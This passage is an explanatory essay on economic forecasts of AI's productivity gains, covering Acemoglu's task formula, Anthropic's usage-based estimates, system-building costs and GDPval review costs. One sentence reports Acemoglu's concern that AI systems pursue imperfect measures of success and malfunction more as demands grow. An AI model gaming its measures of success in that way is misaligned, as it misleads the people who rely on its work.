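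That is about sixteen times Acemoglu's 0.07% a year. As a rough calculation, if AI saved 80% of the time on every task in the sample, a gain of 1.8% a year would mean that AI speeds up tasks worth about 11% of the wage bill. Acemoglu's figure is 4.6%, which accounts for a factor of 2.4 in the gap. The 80% time saving is three times Acemoglu's 27%, and converting it to a logarithmic change doubles it. The rest comes from the difference in labour shares. If the researchers had entered the 80% as a cost cut, their estimate would have been about 0.9% a year instead of 1.8%.

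The 80% is the most doubtful input. Claude estimates it from the chat alone, so it leaves out the time users spend checking and finishing the work elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges this, and notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases none. A saving of 40% on every task would reduce the 1.8% to about 0.6%.

Claude's estimates of task length are also rough. In a test on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, Claude saw only each task's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and overestimating how long a task would take a person exaggerates the time AI saved.

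The forecast has no equivalent of Acemoglu's 23%, because the researchers assume that everyone adopts AI for every task they observed, even where it isn't profitable. They also assume that AI's abilities stay fixed for ten years, which they consider unlikely and which lowers the estimate instead of raising it. They present the result as an exercise based on current use rather than a prediction.

In January, Anthropic (2026) revised the figure in *New building blocks for understanding AI use* to allow for tasks that Claude fails. The new sample was one million Claude.ai conversations and one million transcripts from the interface businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude rated itself successful on 66% of the tasks that require a college degree and 70% of those that require less than a high school education. Speed-ups alone again gave 1.8 points a year. Weighting them by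 the chance of success reduced the gain to 1.2 points for the Claude.ai tasks and 1.0 for the business tasks, which tend to be harder.

Even the revised figure may be too high, since failed attempts also take time. Suppose AI gets through a 90-minute task in 18 minutes, but one attempt in three fails and the person has to do the whole task by hand. The average time is then 18 + 90/3 = 48 minutes, a saving of 47%. If that held for every task, it would cut the original 1.8 points to about 0.7. These assumptions are pessimistic, because a failed draft often leaves something usable and models have improved a good deal since Anthropic collected the sample in November 2025.

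Anthropic's latest work, published by Korinek and colleagues for the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, sets out three scenarios for the period to 2030 instead of a single estimate, and attaches no probabilities to them. The table compares their inputs with the earlier ones. Korinek and colleagues use the logarithm of the fall in cost (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80), but the table shows the equivalent cost cuts, so multiplying across their rows gives less than the published gains. The gap is largest in the extreme scenario, where the product is 9.9% and the published gain is 13.4%.

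| Forecast | Exposed tasks | Fraction automated or assisted | Cost cut per task | Labour share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.535 | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.60 | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 0.60 | 3.1% in 6 years |
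| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 0.60 | 13.4% in 6 years |

The modest scenario nearly matches Acemoglu's forecast, compressed into six years. Anthropic's 1.1% a year from 2025 lies between the substantial scenario, at 0.5%, and the extreme one, at about 2.1%. The corresponding gains in GDP are larger, at 1.6%, 8.3% and 32% by 2030, mainly because the model also lets firms add capital. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that AI does 4%, 12% and nearly a third of the economy's tasks in the three scenarios. These shares are the products of the table's second and third columns.

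### A forecast of 20%

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) uses Acemoglu's formula and concludes that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in ten years. The new input is the saving per task, which comes from an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online. Each worked with one of thirteen AI models or with none. Those with AI earned 81.3% more base pay per minute, and each additional year of model progress reduced the time tasks took by about 8%.

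Merali extends that trend to the middle of the decade, which gives 1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.751, or 175.1%. Multiplying this by the share of tasks that are exposed (19.9%) and a labour share of 0.57 gives 19.9%.

The 175.1% is a productivity gain, whereas Acemoglu's 27%, which Merali's number replaces, is a cost saving. A worker who produces 2.751 times as much per hour needs 1 ÷ 2.751 of the time for each task, so the labour cost of the task falls by about 64%. Merali's starting premium of 81.3% likewise converts to a cost cut of 45%, which is 1.7 times Acemoglu's figure, rather than the three times stated in the paper.

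| How the speed-up enters the formula | Value | Gain in ten years | Gain if only 23% of exposed tasks pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw productivity gain | 1.751 | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| Logarithm | 1.012 | 11.5% | 2.6% |
| Cost cut | 0.636 | 7.2% | 1.7% |

With σ at 0.5, the gain would be about 9.7%, or half of the published figure. A quick check would have shown that the forecast saving of 19.9% exceeds the original labour cost of the exposed tasks, which is 19.9% × 0.57, or 11.3%, of all costs. The careless forecast for the $1,000 invoice had the same error, a saving of $500 on a labour bill of $400. Savings could exceed the original cost only if people bought far more of the work once it was cheap, but Merali assumes that the economy's mix of tasks stays the same.

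The last column of the table, the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate, matters at least as much as the conversion. Merali assumes that automating every exposed task is profitable because computing is cheap compared with professional wages, but this leaves out the cost of building and fitting the systems. Using Acemoglu's 23% and converting the speed-up to a cost cut gives a forecast of 1.7%, which is still more than twice Acemoglu's because the models are better.

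The 81.3% may also overstate the time saved, because it is a rise in average pay per minute, which a few very fast workers can increase a lot. Suppose two people each take 30 minutes to do a $15 task, and AI cuts one person's time to 5 minutes but doesn't change the other's. Average pay per minute rises from $0.50 to $1.75, a gain of 250%, but total working time falls only 42%, from 60 minutes to 35. Merali reports that people without AI took around 25 minutes per task and that participants overall averaged about 26, which is hard to reconcile with AI users working almost twice as fast.

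The gains were also uneven across tasks. AI raised base pay per minute by $0.83 on analysis and writing, but by only $0.18 on tasks that involved several steps and outside tools, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. Participants had only a basic chat window, so current agents would probably do better on the multi-step tasks.

Merali's use of the midpoint year, by contrast, lowers the forecast. The gain over a decade depends on how good AI is at the end of it, when the same trend implies a productivity gain of 317% and a cost cut of 76%. Using that cost cut would raise the forecast from 7.2% to 8.6%. The difference is small because the cost cut is already approaching its ceiling of 100%. If the forecast used the raw productivity gain instead of the cost cut, the same change of year would raise it to about 36%.

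### Objections to the low estimate

Critics of Acemoglu's forecast mainly object that AI models keep improving, that AI may speed up research, and that the formula counts only tasks that already exist.

The complaint about better models is clearly right about the 27%, which comes from experiments with chatbots from 2023 or earlier. But a larger saving on the same tasks doesn't change the total very much. If AI did all the work in Acemoglu's 4.6% at no cost, TFP would rise by 2.5%. If it did all the work in the whole 20% at no cost, TFP would rise by 10.7%. To get a much bigger number, a critic has to argue that AI will be able to do more kinds of work and that firms will find it worthwhile to use it for most of them. Those two assumptions are essentially what separate the substantial and extreme scenarios of Korinek and colleagues from the modest one.

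Acemoglu's reply is mainly about how slowly firms change. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay translated by the Chinese site Huxiu, he expects that within ten years AI will be able to take over less than 5% of work completely. He argues that AI's striking results in coding and radiology come from settings where the context is clear and the task well defined. He cites the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was 95% accurate in 1997 but brought consumers little benefit over the next twenty years because of company takeovers, compatibility problems and a poor choice of market. His numerical estimate had also changed little. In June, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, gave it as roughly 0.55% over the next decade.

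The dictation story supports a forecast of slow adoption better than a forecast of limited ability, but it doesn't show how fast today's firms will adopt AI. Korinek and colleagues observe that AI use has grown quickly while its effects on the labour market have been fairly muted so far. They point out that we would see this whether the effects were going to stay small or a much larger change had only just begun.

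Research is harder to fit into the formula, because Hulten's theorem, as Acemoglu applies it, counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work. If AI helps scientists find new materials or medicines, productivity can rise in industries that hardly use AI themselves. Acemoglu leaves out such advances because he considers them unlikely to matter much within ten years. Korinek and colleagues include them and find that they add well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. In their model, laboratory work and other physical tasks slow research, and new ideas take time to accumulate. They think this estimate is probably a lower bound, since the model omits some ways that research and automation would speed each other up. AI Frontiers contrasts Acemoglu's forecast with Korinek's earlier scenarios, in which growth reaches 18% a year, and identifies whether AI can automate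 innovation as one of three questions behind the gap.

The remaining gap is new tasks, because past technologies created work that nobody had done before, and a calculation based on today's O*NET list leaves such work out. Acemoglu accepts this but adds that new tasks are not always beneficial. For example, companies may pay people to design algorithms that manipulate users online, and GDP would count that as output even if it left the public worse off. He also thinks the industry could get more out of AI by building tools that help workers, such as one that tells teachers which students are likely to struggle with a lesson, than by trying to replace workers.

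Much of the disagreement now concerns agents, which could take over whole jobs, whereas chatbots only speed up parts of them. At a roundtable that the Italian foundation Astrid reposted as *Who Will Actually Thrive in the Hybrid A.I. Human Work Force*, Acemoglu called the idea that agents will do much of the work while people merely supervise "very unrealistic". In October 2026 he developed the argument in a series of posts, which the economist Joshua Gans collected with his own replies as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). Acemoglu objects to treating autonomous, goal-driven behaviour as a sign of intelligence, since plants and insects show it too. He suspects that AI companies are producing "distorted intelligence", meaning systems that pursue imperfect measures of success and become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. He would limit these systems to safe uses.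 Gans answers that such limits would stifle experimentation, and that people can learn to manage flawed AI as they have learned to manage flawed people.

Neither economist estimates this effect, but we can do so with the formula. If agents did the work and people only supervised, the labour saving might be nearer 80% than 27%. Applied to Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks, that would raise the ten-year gain from 0.66% to about 2%. Reliable agents would probably also make more tasks worth automating, and the gain would grow in proportion.

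## The cost of building and fitting the system

An AI system may be able to do a task and still cost more than the people who do it now. Someone has to build the system, connect it to the firm's data and keep it working, and most of that costs the same whether the system handles a hundred jobs or a million. The firm can recover the money only from the labour the system replaces, so the same technology may save money at a large firm but not at a small one with less labour to replace.

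### Five bakers and a camera

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small bakery. Bakers visually check their ingredients for spoilage, which a camera with computer vision (software that recognises what is in an image) could do instead. O*NET data imply that checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's duties. For five bakers earning $48,000 each, the task costs about $14,400 a year (5 × $48,000 × 0.06). If the $48,000 leaves out benefits, the cost is nearer $21,000.

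The cheapest system in the study costs $165,000 to build, which takes two engineers about six months, and $122,840 a year to maintain. With the building cost spread over five years, which the researchers take as the life of a system, the total is about $156,000 a year before interest, eleven times what the bakery would save.

Each baker's share of the task is worth $2,880 a year, so the cheap system would break even at about 54 bakers. The study's standard system costs about $596,000 a year on the same basis and would need about 207 bakers, plus more to cover training data and computing. Svanberg and colleagues call this break-even size the minimum viable scale, which an industrial bakery might reach but a high-street shop would not.

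### How the study reached 23%

The researchers went through nearly 20,000 O*NET tasks by hand and picked out 414 in US nonfarm businesses that a vision system could take over. They then recruited people online who knew the jobs, an average of about nine per task, and asked them for the highest error rate a qualified worker could have. The researchers used the answers to set the accuracy each system would need. The respondents also said whether images of the work already existed and how expensive it would be to collect them.

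The next step was to price a system with that accuracy:

cost of the system = engineering + data + training + five years of maintenance, retraining and running

The researchers discount later years at 5% and assume that computing gets 22% cheaper each year. The amount of data needed rises very steeply with accuracy, so the last few percentage points of accuracy can cost more than all the rest.

"Beyond AI Exposure" uses the same engineering cost for every task: $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Both figures come from a single project, in which IBM and a client built a forecasting system that had nothing to do with images. Six IBM engineers, at $40,000 a month each, account for $1.44 million of the building cost, while the client's own engineers are counted at $16,666 a month. The IBM rate looks more like a consultancy's price than its cost. A client that hires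 IBM has to pay that rate, but a firm with good engineers of its own could probably build the system for much less.

Finally, the researchers compared each system's cost with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task, including benefits, and assumed that a firm automates whenever the system is cheaper. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of US nonfarm pay, and those that are cheaper to automate account for 0.4%, which is 23% of the pay for vision tasks when calculated from unrounded figures.

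Changing one cost assumption at a time, such as cutting the engineering cost by four fifths, never raised the share above 33%. With free data, free computing and only the small engineering team to pay for, it reached 49%. The share is limited because vision work is spread thinly over many firms and occupations. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. The estimate is less certain for the most demanding tasks, because about 40% of them need an accuracy above 95%, which is outside the range of the data used for the cost formula.

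The 23% figure is for computer vision at 2022 and 2023 costs. Acemoglu applies it to all kinds of AI, which is questionable. Svanberg and colleagues expect their approach to apply to language models, but they note that language skills transfer between settings better than vision does and firms often already have plenty of text. Both differences would make more language tasks worth automating.

### Why partial automation can be cheaper

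The 2024 study treats each task as all or nothing. In a follow-up, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let the firm choose how accurate a system to buy and leave the rest of the task to people. Its total cost is then

labour cost × (1 − d·r) + K

where d is the share of the task's time that goes on looking at things, r is the share of that time the AI saves, and K is the cost of the AI. A more accurate system saves more labour, so r and K rise together, but K rises faster and faster.

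To estimate r, Li and colleagues measure how much uncertainty the AI removes. Suppose a zoologist must identify an animal from 500 equally likely species. On the paper's logarithmic scale, the uncertainty is ln 500, or about 6.2. If the AI narrows the choice to about nine species, 2.2 remains. If a competent zoologist's answer would leave 0.2, the AI has done (6.2 − 2.2) ÷ (6.2 − 0.2) of the work, or 67%. This method assumes that people take time in proportion to the uncertainty they resolve, which psychologists have found for simple choices. The assumption may not hold for a zoologist who distrusts the shortlist and starts again.

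The researchers then trained a vision model under 80 combinations of data, model size and task difficulty to see how r rises with spending. On a simple two-way choice, a small training budget gave an r of 80%. Using four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large raised it only to 91%. With 500 categories, the same increase raised r from 35% to 75%.

A firm might stop short of full automation because automating only part of a task can save more money. In a hypothetical example, a task costs $400,000 in labour. One system does 80% of it for $100,000, and a better one does all of it for $350,000. The first saves $220,000 and the second only $50,000, because removing the last $80,000 of labour costs another $250,000.

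Li and colleagues find that when every firm builds its own systems, automating 10.8% of the exposed pay is worthwhile, 8.4 points through partial automation and 2.4 through full automation. Allowing partial automation ought to raise the 2024 figure of 23%, so the lower result must come from other changes. Their systems need retraining six times a year instead of once, and engineering costs 21% more after adjusting for wage growth. They also require systems to match a worker's typical error rate instead of the worst acceptable one, which is probably a stricter standard. The drop from 23% to 11% therefore reflects how much these estimates depend on their inputs. It doesn't mean that automation became less attractive between the two studies.

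### One system for many firms

Both studies find that much more work is worth automating if firms can share systems. If a single system did each task for the whole US economy, 88% of exposed pay would be worth automating according to Svanberg and colleagues, and 99.6% according to Li and colleagues. Most of the gain comes with much less sharing. In the 2026 model, one system per industry group, a fairly narrow category in the official classification, already brings the share to 96.7%.

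Sharing also weakens the case for partial automation, because when thousands of firms split the cost of a system, even the expensive last points of accuracy are worth paying for. In Li and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy, full automation covers 95.8% of exposed pay and partial automation less than 4%, although they describe partial automation as often the cheapest outcome in the long run. Partial automation lasts only where sharing is difficult or the task is very complex. With one system per industry group, vision systems would automate 24% of airport security screeners' work, which is nearly all the visual work in the job. They would automate about 6% of zoologists' work, less than half of the visual part, because zoologists have to tell apart more than 250 categories.

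These shares come from comparing the cost of labour with the cost of building and running the system, but a firm that buys from a vendor pays the vendor's price. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, two of the 2024 study's researchers add the condition that providers keep prices competitive, and warn that a single provider would have little reason to do that in markets where high development costs keep others out.

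Getting firms to share a system is expensive too. Svanberg and colleagues point out that vendors must find and persuade each customer, that firms may not want to hand over their data, and that a system trained to find broken bones in X-rays may not detect cancer on ultrasound. In their simulation, shared systems that grow by 5% a year take decades to reach their full potential, while those that grow by 20% a year bring substantial automation within ten years.

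### What the buyer of a general model still pays for

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now sell general models by the call, which solves much of the sharing problem because the provider spreads the cost of development over all its customers. The buyer often has no training to do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on 20 case studies and a survey of practitioners, reports that 70% of the agents firms use rely on prompting an off-the-shelf model instead of adjusting its weights. For that kind of work, the $1.8 million vision project is a poor guide to the cost.

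The remaining costs are connecting the model to the firm's data, changing how people work, testing, and maintenance, and a comparison of costs per job can easily miss them. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) puts the cost of booking a medical appointment at $0.0324 with an AI agent and $0.75 with a receptionist, and reports a 23-fold saving. The $0.0324 covers the model, a database search, an email and a share of the infrastructure, but not building the agent or fitting it to a clinic's calendar. At 20,000 bookings a year, the saving is about $14,000, almost exactly the same as the potential saving in the bakery. If the agent cost as much as the cheap vision system, a clinic would need about 217,000 bookings a year to break even, and at a tenth of that cost it would still need about 22,000. The receptionist's cost also looks low. At 20 calls an hour, $0.75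 a call comes to $15 an hour, which is closer to a bare wage than to the full cost of employing someone.

Testing is one of the few fitting costs that have been measured in detail. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports that clinicians spent 919 hours writing 1,646 sets of scoring criteria for an agent that works inside electronic health records. At $100 an hour, their time would cost about $92,000, while the computing for each new version of the system cost about $3,600. OpenAI's o3 model wrote another 823 sets for about $14 in total. If those sets are good enough, AI will sharply cut this part of the fitting cost, and it could do the same for other fitting work that consists mostly of skilled people's time.

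Firms also have to repeat their testing whenever the provider changes the model. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products, and 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task. Project budgets rarely include this time, so many firms probably understate the cost of integration.

Preparing data is often the most expensive part. In Bain's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why*, based on a 2026 survey of 951 respondents, 41% named data access and integration as a barrier, more than named any other. Companies that met their targets cited it slightly more often than those that missed, at 44% against 40%, so it seems to be an expense of successful projects as much as a cause of failure. Woerner, Sebastian and colleagues (2025) describe how the US insurer Guardian had to upgrade old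 mainframe systems and bring scattered data together before it could expand its use of AI. One pilot there cut the time to prepare a proposal from 5–7 days to 24 hours. Guardian would have needed some of the mainframe work anyway, so how much of it to charge to that pilot is a matter of judgement.

Changing how people work is harder to price. Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) studied 51 successful deployments for *The Enterprise AI Playbook* and stress that AI requires large investments in redesigning processes, training staff and reorganising. According to MCPBundles' *Stanford Studied 51 Successful Enterprise AI Deployments*, the hardest part in 77% of their cases was change management, data quality or process redesign. Because the sample includes only successes, it leaves out the cost of projects that firms paid for and then abandoned, which the successful projects have to cover.

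*The Integrator Advantage* (2026) lists what a small or medium-sized company needs before it lets an agent act on its own, including a redesigned process, rules on what the agent may access, quality monitoring and a plan for incidents. A firm with 30 employees needs roughly the same things as one with 3,000, and most of them involve several people, such as the business owner, IT staff and whoever handles data protection. Development time also adds to the cost. Stanford University (2025) reports that its hospital software ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record, had been in development since 2023.

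A buyer with a large, repetitive workload can also spend more up front to lower the cost of each job. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can turn a general model's abilities into a cheap, reusable tool. If each call to the general model cost 5 cents, and a tool that cost $5,000 to build did the same job for 0.2 cents, the firm would recover the cost of building it after about 104,000 jobs. With fewer jobs than that, the firm would spend less by continuing to pay per call.

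### The same system at two scales

The $1,000 invoice shows how much scale matters. After review, the AI saved $140 of labour per job and cost $20 to run, leaving $120 per job to pay for the system. The table uses the two vision systems' costs, assumes a five-year life and no interest, and treats the $20 as computing alone. Maintenance recurs every year, so it belongs in the running cost k, not the integration cost f, but its cost per job also falls with scale.

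| System | Jobs a year | f, share of price | Maintenance, share of price | Saving, share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap ($165,000 to build) | 1,000 | 3.3% | 12.3% | −3.6% |
| Cheap ($165,000 to build) | 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 0.012% | 12.0% |
| Standard ($1,765,000 to build) | 1,000 | 35.3% | 24.3% | −47.6% |
| Standard ($1,765,000 to build) | 1,000,000 | 0.035% | 0.024% | 11.9% |

A forecaster can ignore the cost of building the system at a million jobs a year, where even a tenfold error in it would barely matter, but at a thousand jobs a year that cost determines whether there is any saving. The cheap system breaks even at about 1,300 jobs a year and the standard one at about 5,000. The assumed life of the system also matters at the small scale. If a better product replaces the cheap system after two years instead of five, f at 1,000 jobs a year rises from 3.3% to 8.3%.

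A million $1,000 jobs a year means $1 billion in sales, which few firms reach alone. More often, a vendor would serve something like 1,000 firms with 1,000 jobs a year each. Building the standard system would still cost only 35 cents a job. But if each firm also spent $100,000 of its own on data, testing and new procedures, that would add $20 a job when spread over five years, or 2% of the price, however many customers the vendor signed up.

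## The human work that remains: review, correction and overhead

After a firm has built a system and connected it to its data, people still have to read its output, correct some of it and redo the worst by hand. The saving identity counts this work as v, for which the $1,000 invoice used an invented value of 0.3. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval allows a better estimate, because its researchers timed the reviewers as well as the model.

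### Tasks priced in wages

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including software engineers, nurses and journalists. It covers the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck.

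The published results cover 220 of these tasks. Other professionals from the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

GDPval values a task by multiplying the time a professional would need for it by the median hourly wage in the occupation. This measures a cost, whereas the Remote Labor Index uses the client's fee. In the set of 220 tasks, the average value is $398, well above the median of $175, because a few long tasks are worth thousands.

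These values are probably too low, because the wage data leave out benefits, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that experts this experienced cost more than the median. This hardly affects the ratios below, since the same wages apply to both the expert and the reviewer, but it makes the dollar savings look smaller.

### Trying once, then fixing

The cost analysis uses slightly lower averages for an expert, 404 minutes and $361 per task. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, does the task 90 times faster and 474 times more cheaply, for about 76 cents. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced the benchmark, described frontier models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts".

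These ratios assume that nobody looks at the output. Patwardhan and colleagues also work out the cost when an expert runs the model once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

The expected cost of a task is M + R + (1 − w) × H, where M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of the review and H is the cost of the expert doing the whole task. The win rate, w, is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work to the expert's. GPT-5 cost $0.76 to run and had a win rate of 39%. The review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86, and the expert doing the whole task cost $361. The expected cost is therefore 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307.

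Using GPT-5 saves only 15% compared with the expert. Of the $307 cost, $220 goes to redoing failed work and less than a dollar to the model.

The expert could also keep running the model until a result is good enough. This takes 1/w attempts on average, so the cost is (M + R)/w, or about $222, and the published ratio rises to 1.63. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A task the model has failed once is probably hard for it, which would make retrying less useful. But the expert can improve the instructions after seeing what went wrong, and will read the next version faster. Patwardhan and colleagues think that, on balance, their formula understates the savings from using the model.

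### The review floor

Trying the model once costs less than the expert only if M + R + (1 − w) × H is below H, so w must be above (M + R)/H. With these figures the threshold is 87/361, or about 24%. The firm spends the $87 on the model and review whether or not the attempt succeeds, and avoids the expert's $361 only if it does.

GPT-4o, an older model, had a win rate of 12.5%, which was below the break-even threshold. Using it once cost about 11% more than having the expert do everything. Retrying has the same threshold because each attempt has the same cost and chance of success. With GPT-4o, repeated attempts nearly doubled the cost.

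Even a model that always won would cost $87 per task, almost all of it for review. That is 4.2 times cheaper than the expert. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) does the same calculation for time instead of money and finds that GPT-5 could make the work at most 3.6 times faster, even if its output never needed fixing. This is an example of Amdahl's law from computer design, by which the part of a job that a tool can't speed up limits the overall gain.

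The floor depends heavily on review time, which varies a lot. GDPval's graders, who had to understand an unfamiliar request and rank several answers to it, needed 27% of the time the expert took to do the task. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators needed less than 1% of the time the freelancers took, because they only had to judge whether the work was acceptable. A manager who knows the job would probably need less than GDPval's 109 minutes, but someone who has to vouch for every figure might need more.

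### Newer models

OpenAI's later models win far more often. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

The 84.9% counts both wins and ties, whereas the cost formula counts only work that graders rated better. This difference probably matters little for GPT-5. A press report, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*, says GPT-5 was better than or on par with experts 40.6% of the time, close to the 39.0% in the cost analysis. Newer models may tie more often, but tied work is usable and need not be redone, so counting ties seems reasonable here.

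The table changes only the win rate, keeping GPT-5's running cost at 76 cents and the review at $86. The last column uses the v for a single attempt in the $1,000 invoice and leaves its other values unchanged.

| Model | Win rate | Times cheaper, one try | v, one try | Times cheaper, repeated tries | v, repeated tries | Saving on the invoice, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.63 | 0.61 | −2.0% |
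| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1.9 | 0.53 | 2.9 | 0.34 | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.6 | 0.39 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 7.2% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 4.2 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 10.2% |

The invented v of 0.3 is close to what GPT-5.5 would give with repeated tries, but it would have been much too optimistic for GPT-5. With a single attempt, the firm in the example would have lost money on every job.

Once the win rate passes about 76%, review costs more than redoing failed work. For GPT-5.5, redoing failed work costs $55 per task and review costs $86. Halving the review time would save $43 per task, nearly as much as eliminating every remaining failure.

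Naive speed and cost ratios can move in the opposite direction from the real saving. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times as fast as experts at less than 1% of the cost, according to a news item on Briefly. GPT-5 had been 90 times as fast, so a forecaster looking only at raw speed would have thought the newer model much less useful.

Since the summer, OpenAI has used a different scale. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a rating of 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The ratings use Elo, a system from chess where the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* puts human experts' work at about 1,000. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of about 748 points implies that the model's work would beat the experts' nearly 99% of the time.

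That figure is probably too generous. The same formula predicts a win rate of about 94% for GPT-5.5, which is rated 1,494, but human graders gave it only 84.9%, even with ties counted as wins. Ratings from the newest version of the test can't be converted, because Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* sets its scale by another AI model instead of by people. The uncertainty matters less than it used to. Even at a 99% win rate, a single attempt would cost about a quarter as much as the expert, because the review still costs $86.

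### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every loss as work that the expert must redo from scratch. Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts review the work on which GPT-5 lost, and these experts rated only about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic. In about 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's version. They rated the rest, roughly half, as acceptable but weaker than the human's.

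If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic work, about 18% of tasks would need redoing instead of 61%. With a single attempt, GPT-5 would then be 2.4 times cheaper than the expert, instead of 1.18 times. Part of that saving would come from accepting worse work, which a client may notice.

The published ratio is also too high because the calculation multiplies the average failure rate by the average cost of a task, although GPT-5 and the other models fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose half of the tasks cost $100 and the model wins 60% of them, while the other half cost $622 and it wins 18%. The averages are still $361 and 39%, but redoing the failures now costs $275 per task instead of $220. That raises the total to $362, which eliminates the saving. A firm could avoid some of this cost by giving the model only the short tasks, as long as it also spent less time reviewing them.

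GDPval also gives the model a complete brief. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. At the expert's average wage, half an hour writing a better brief would cost about $27, half of the $54 that GPT-5 saves with a single attempt. An expert doing the task alone wouldn't need to write a brief, but a manager delegating it to a colleague would.

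Firms review human work too. If a supervisor spent $86 checking the expert's work, the human route would cost $447. That would be 1.24 times the cost of the GPT-5 route with a single attempt, and 2.9 times the cost of the GPT-5.5 route. The formula also assumes that the expert's work is always good enough.

The formula also leaves out the cost of severe mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. That is a little under 2% of everything it produced. If reviewers missed one in five of these, about one task in 270 would go out with a catastrophic error, and at $15,000 each, those errors would cancel the saving from a single attempt at each task. People make such mistakes too, so the relevant figure is how many more or fewer the firm makes with the AI.

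### Trials that timed the work

GDPval's reviewers were grading, so people who use AI in their jobs may check its output more or less than they did. Controlled trials measure how long workers actually take, and Lijo lists the results of several trials alongside the quality of the work.

| Trial | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Short programming task (2023) | 56% less | 7 points more successes, possibly by chance |
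| Professional writing (2023) | 40% less | Grades 18% higher |
| Consultants, task the model did well (2026) | 25% less | Scores 30–34% higher |
| Consultants, task the model did badly (2026) | 18–30% less | 14–25 points more wrong answers |
| Physicians' cases (2025) | 119 seconds more per case | Reasoning scores 6.5% higher |
| Experienced open-source developers (2025) | 19% more | 5 minutes more fixing after review, possibly by chance |

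In the consulting trial, the researchers deliberately picked a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred tasks, so it saved time overall only if correcting each extra wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. Redoing those tasks by hand would use up about 9 of the 11.5 minutes saved per task.

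Measured by time alone, that would count as a success, because the consultants checked too little and the cost of their mistakes fell on someone else. A forecast that uses the time saving from such a trial leaves out part of v.

The developer trial comes closest to measuring correction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced developers work on 246 real software issues, randomly allowing or barring AI on each. On issues with records, developers who had used AI spent 14.9 minutes fixing their code after colleagues reviewed it, compared with 9.7 minutes when they hadn't used AI. With so few developers, this gap could be due to chance, and the 19% slowdown could be too, according to one of Lijo's methods.

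The tools in the original trial were from early 2025 and have improved a great deal. In METR's follow-up later that year, nine returning developers were about 18% faster with AI, though METR warns that the choice of participants and tasks may have skewed the result. The original trial has a more useful finding for forecasters: developers misjudged their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points, which makes surveys of time saved a poor source for v.

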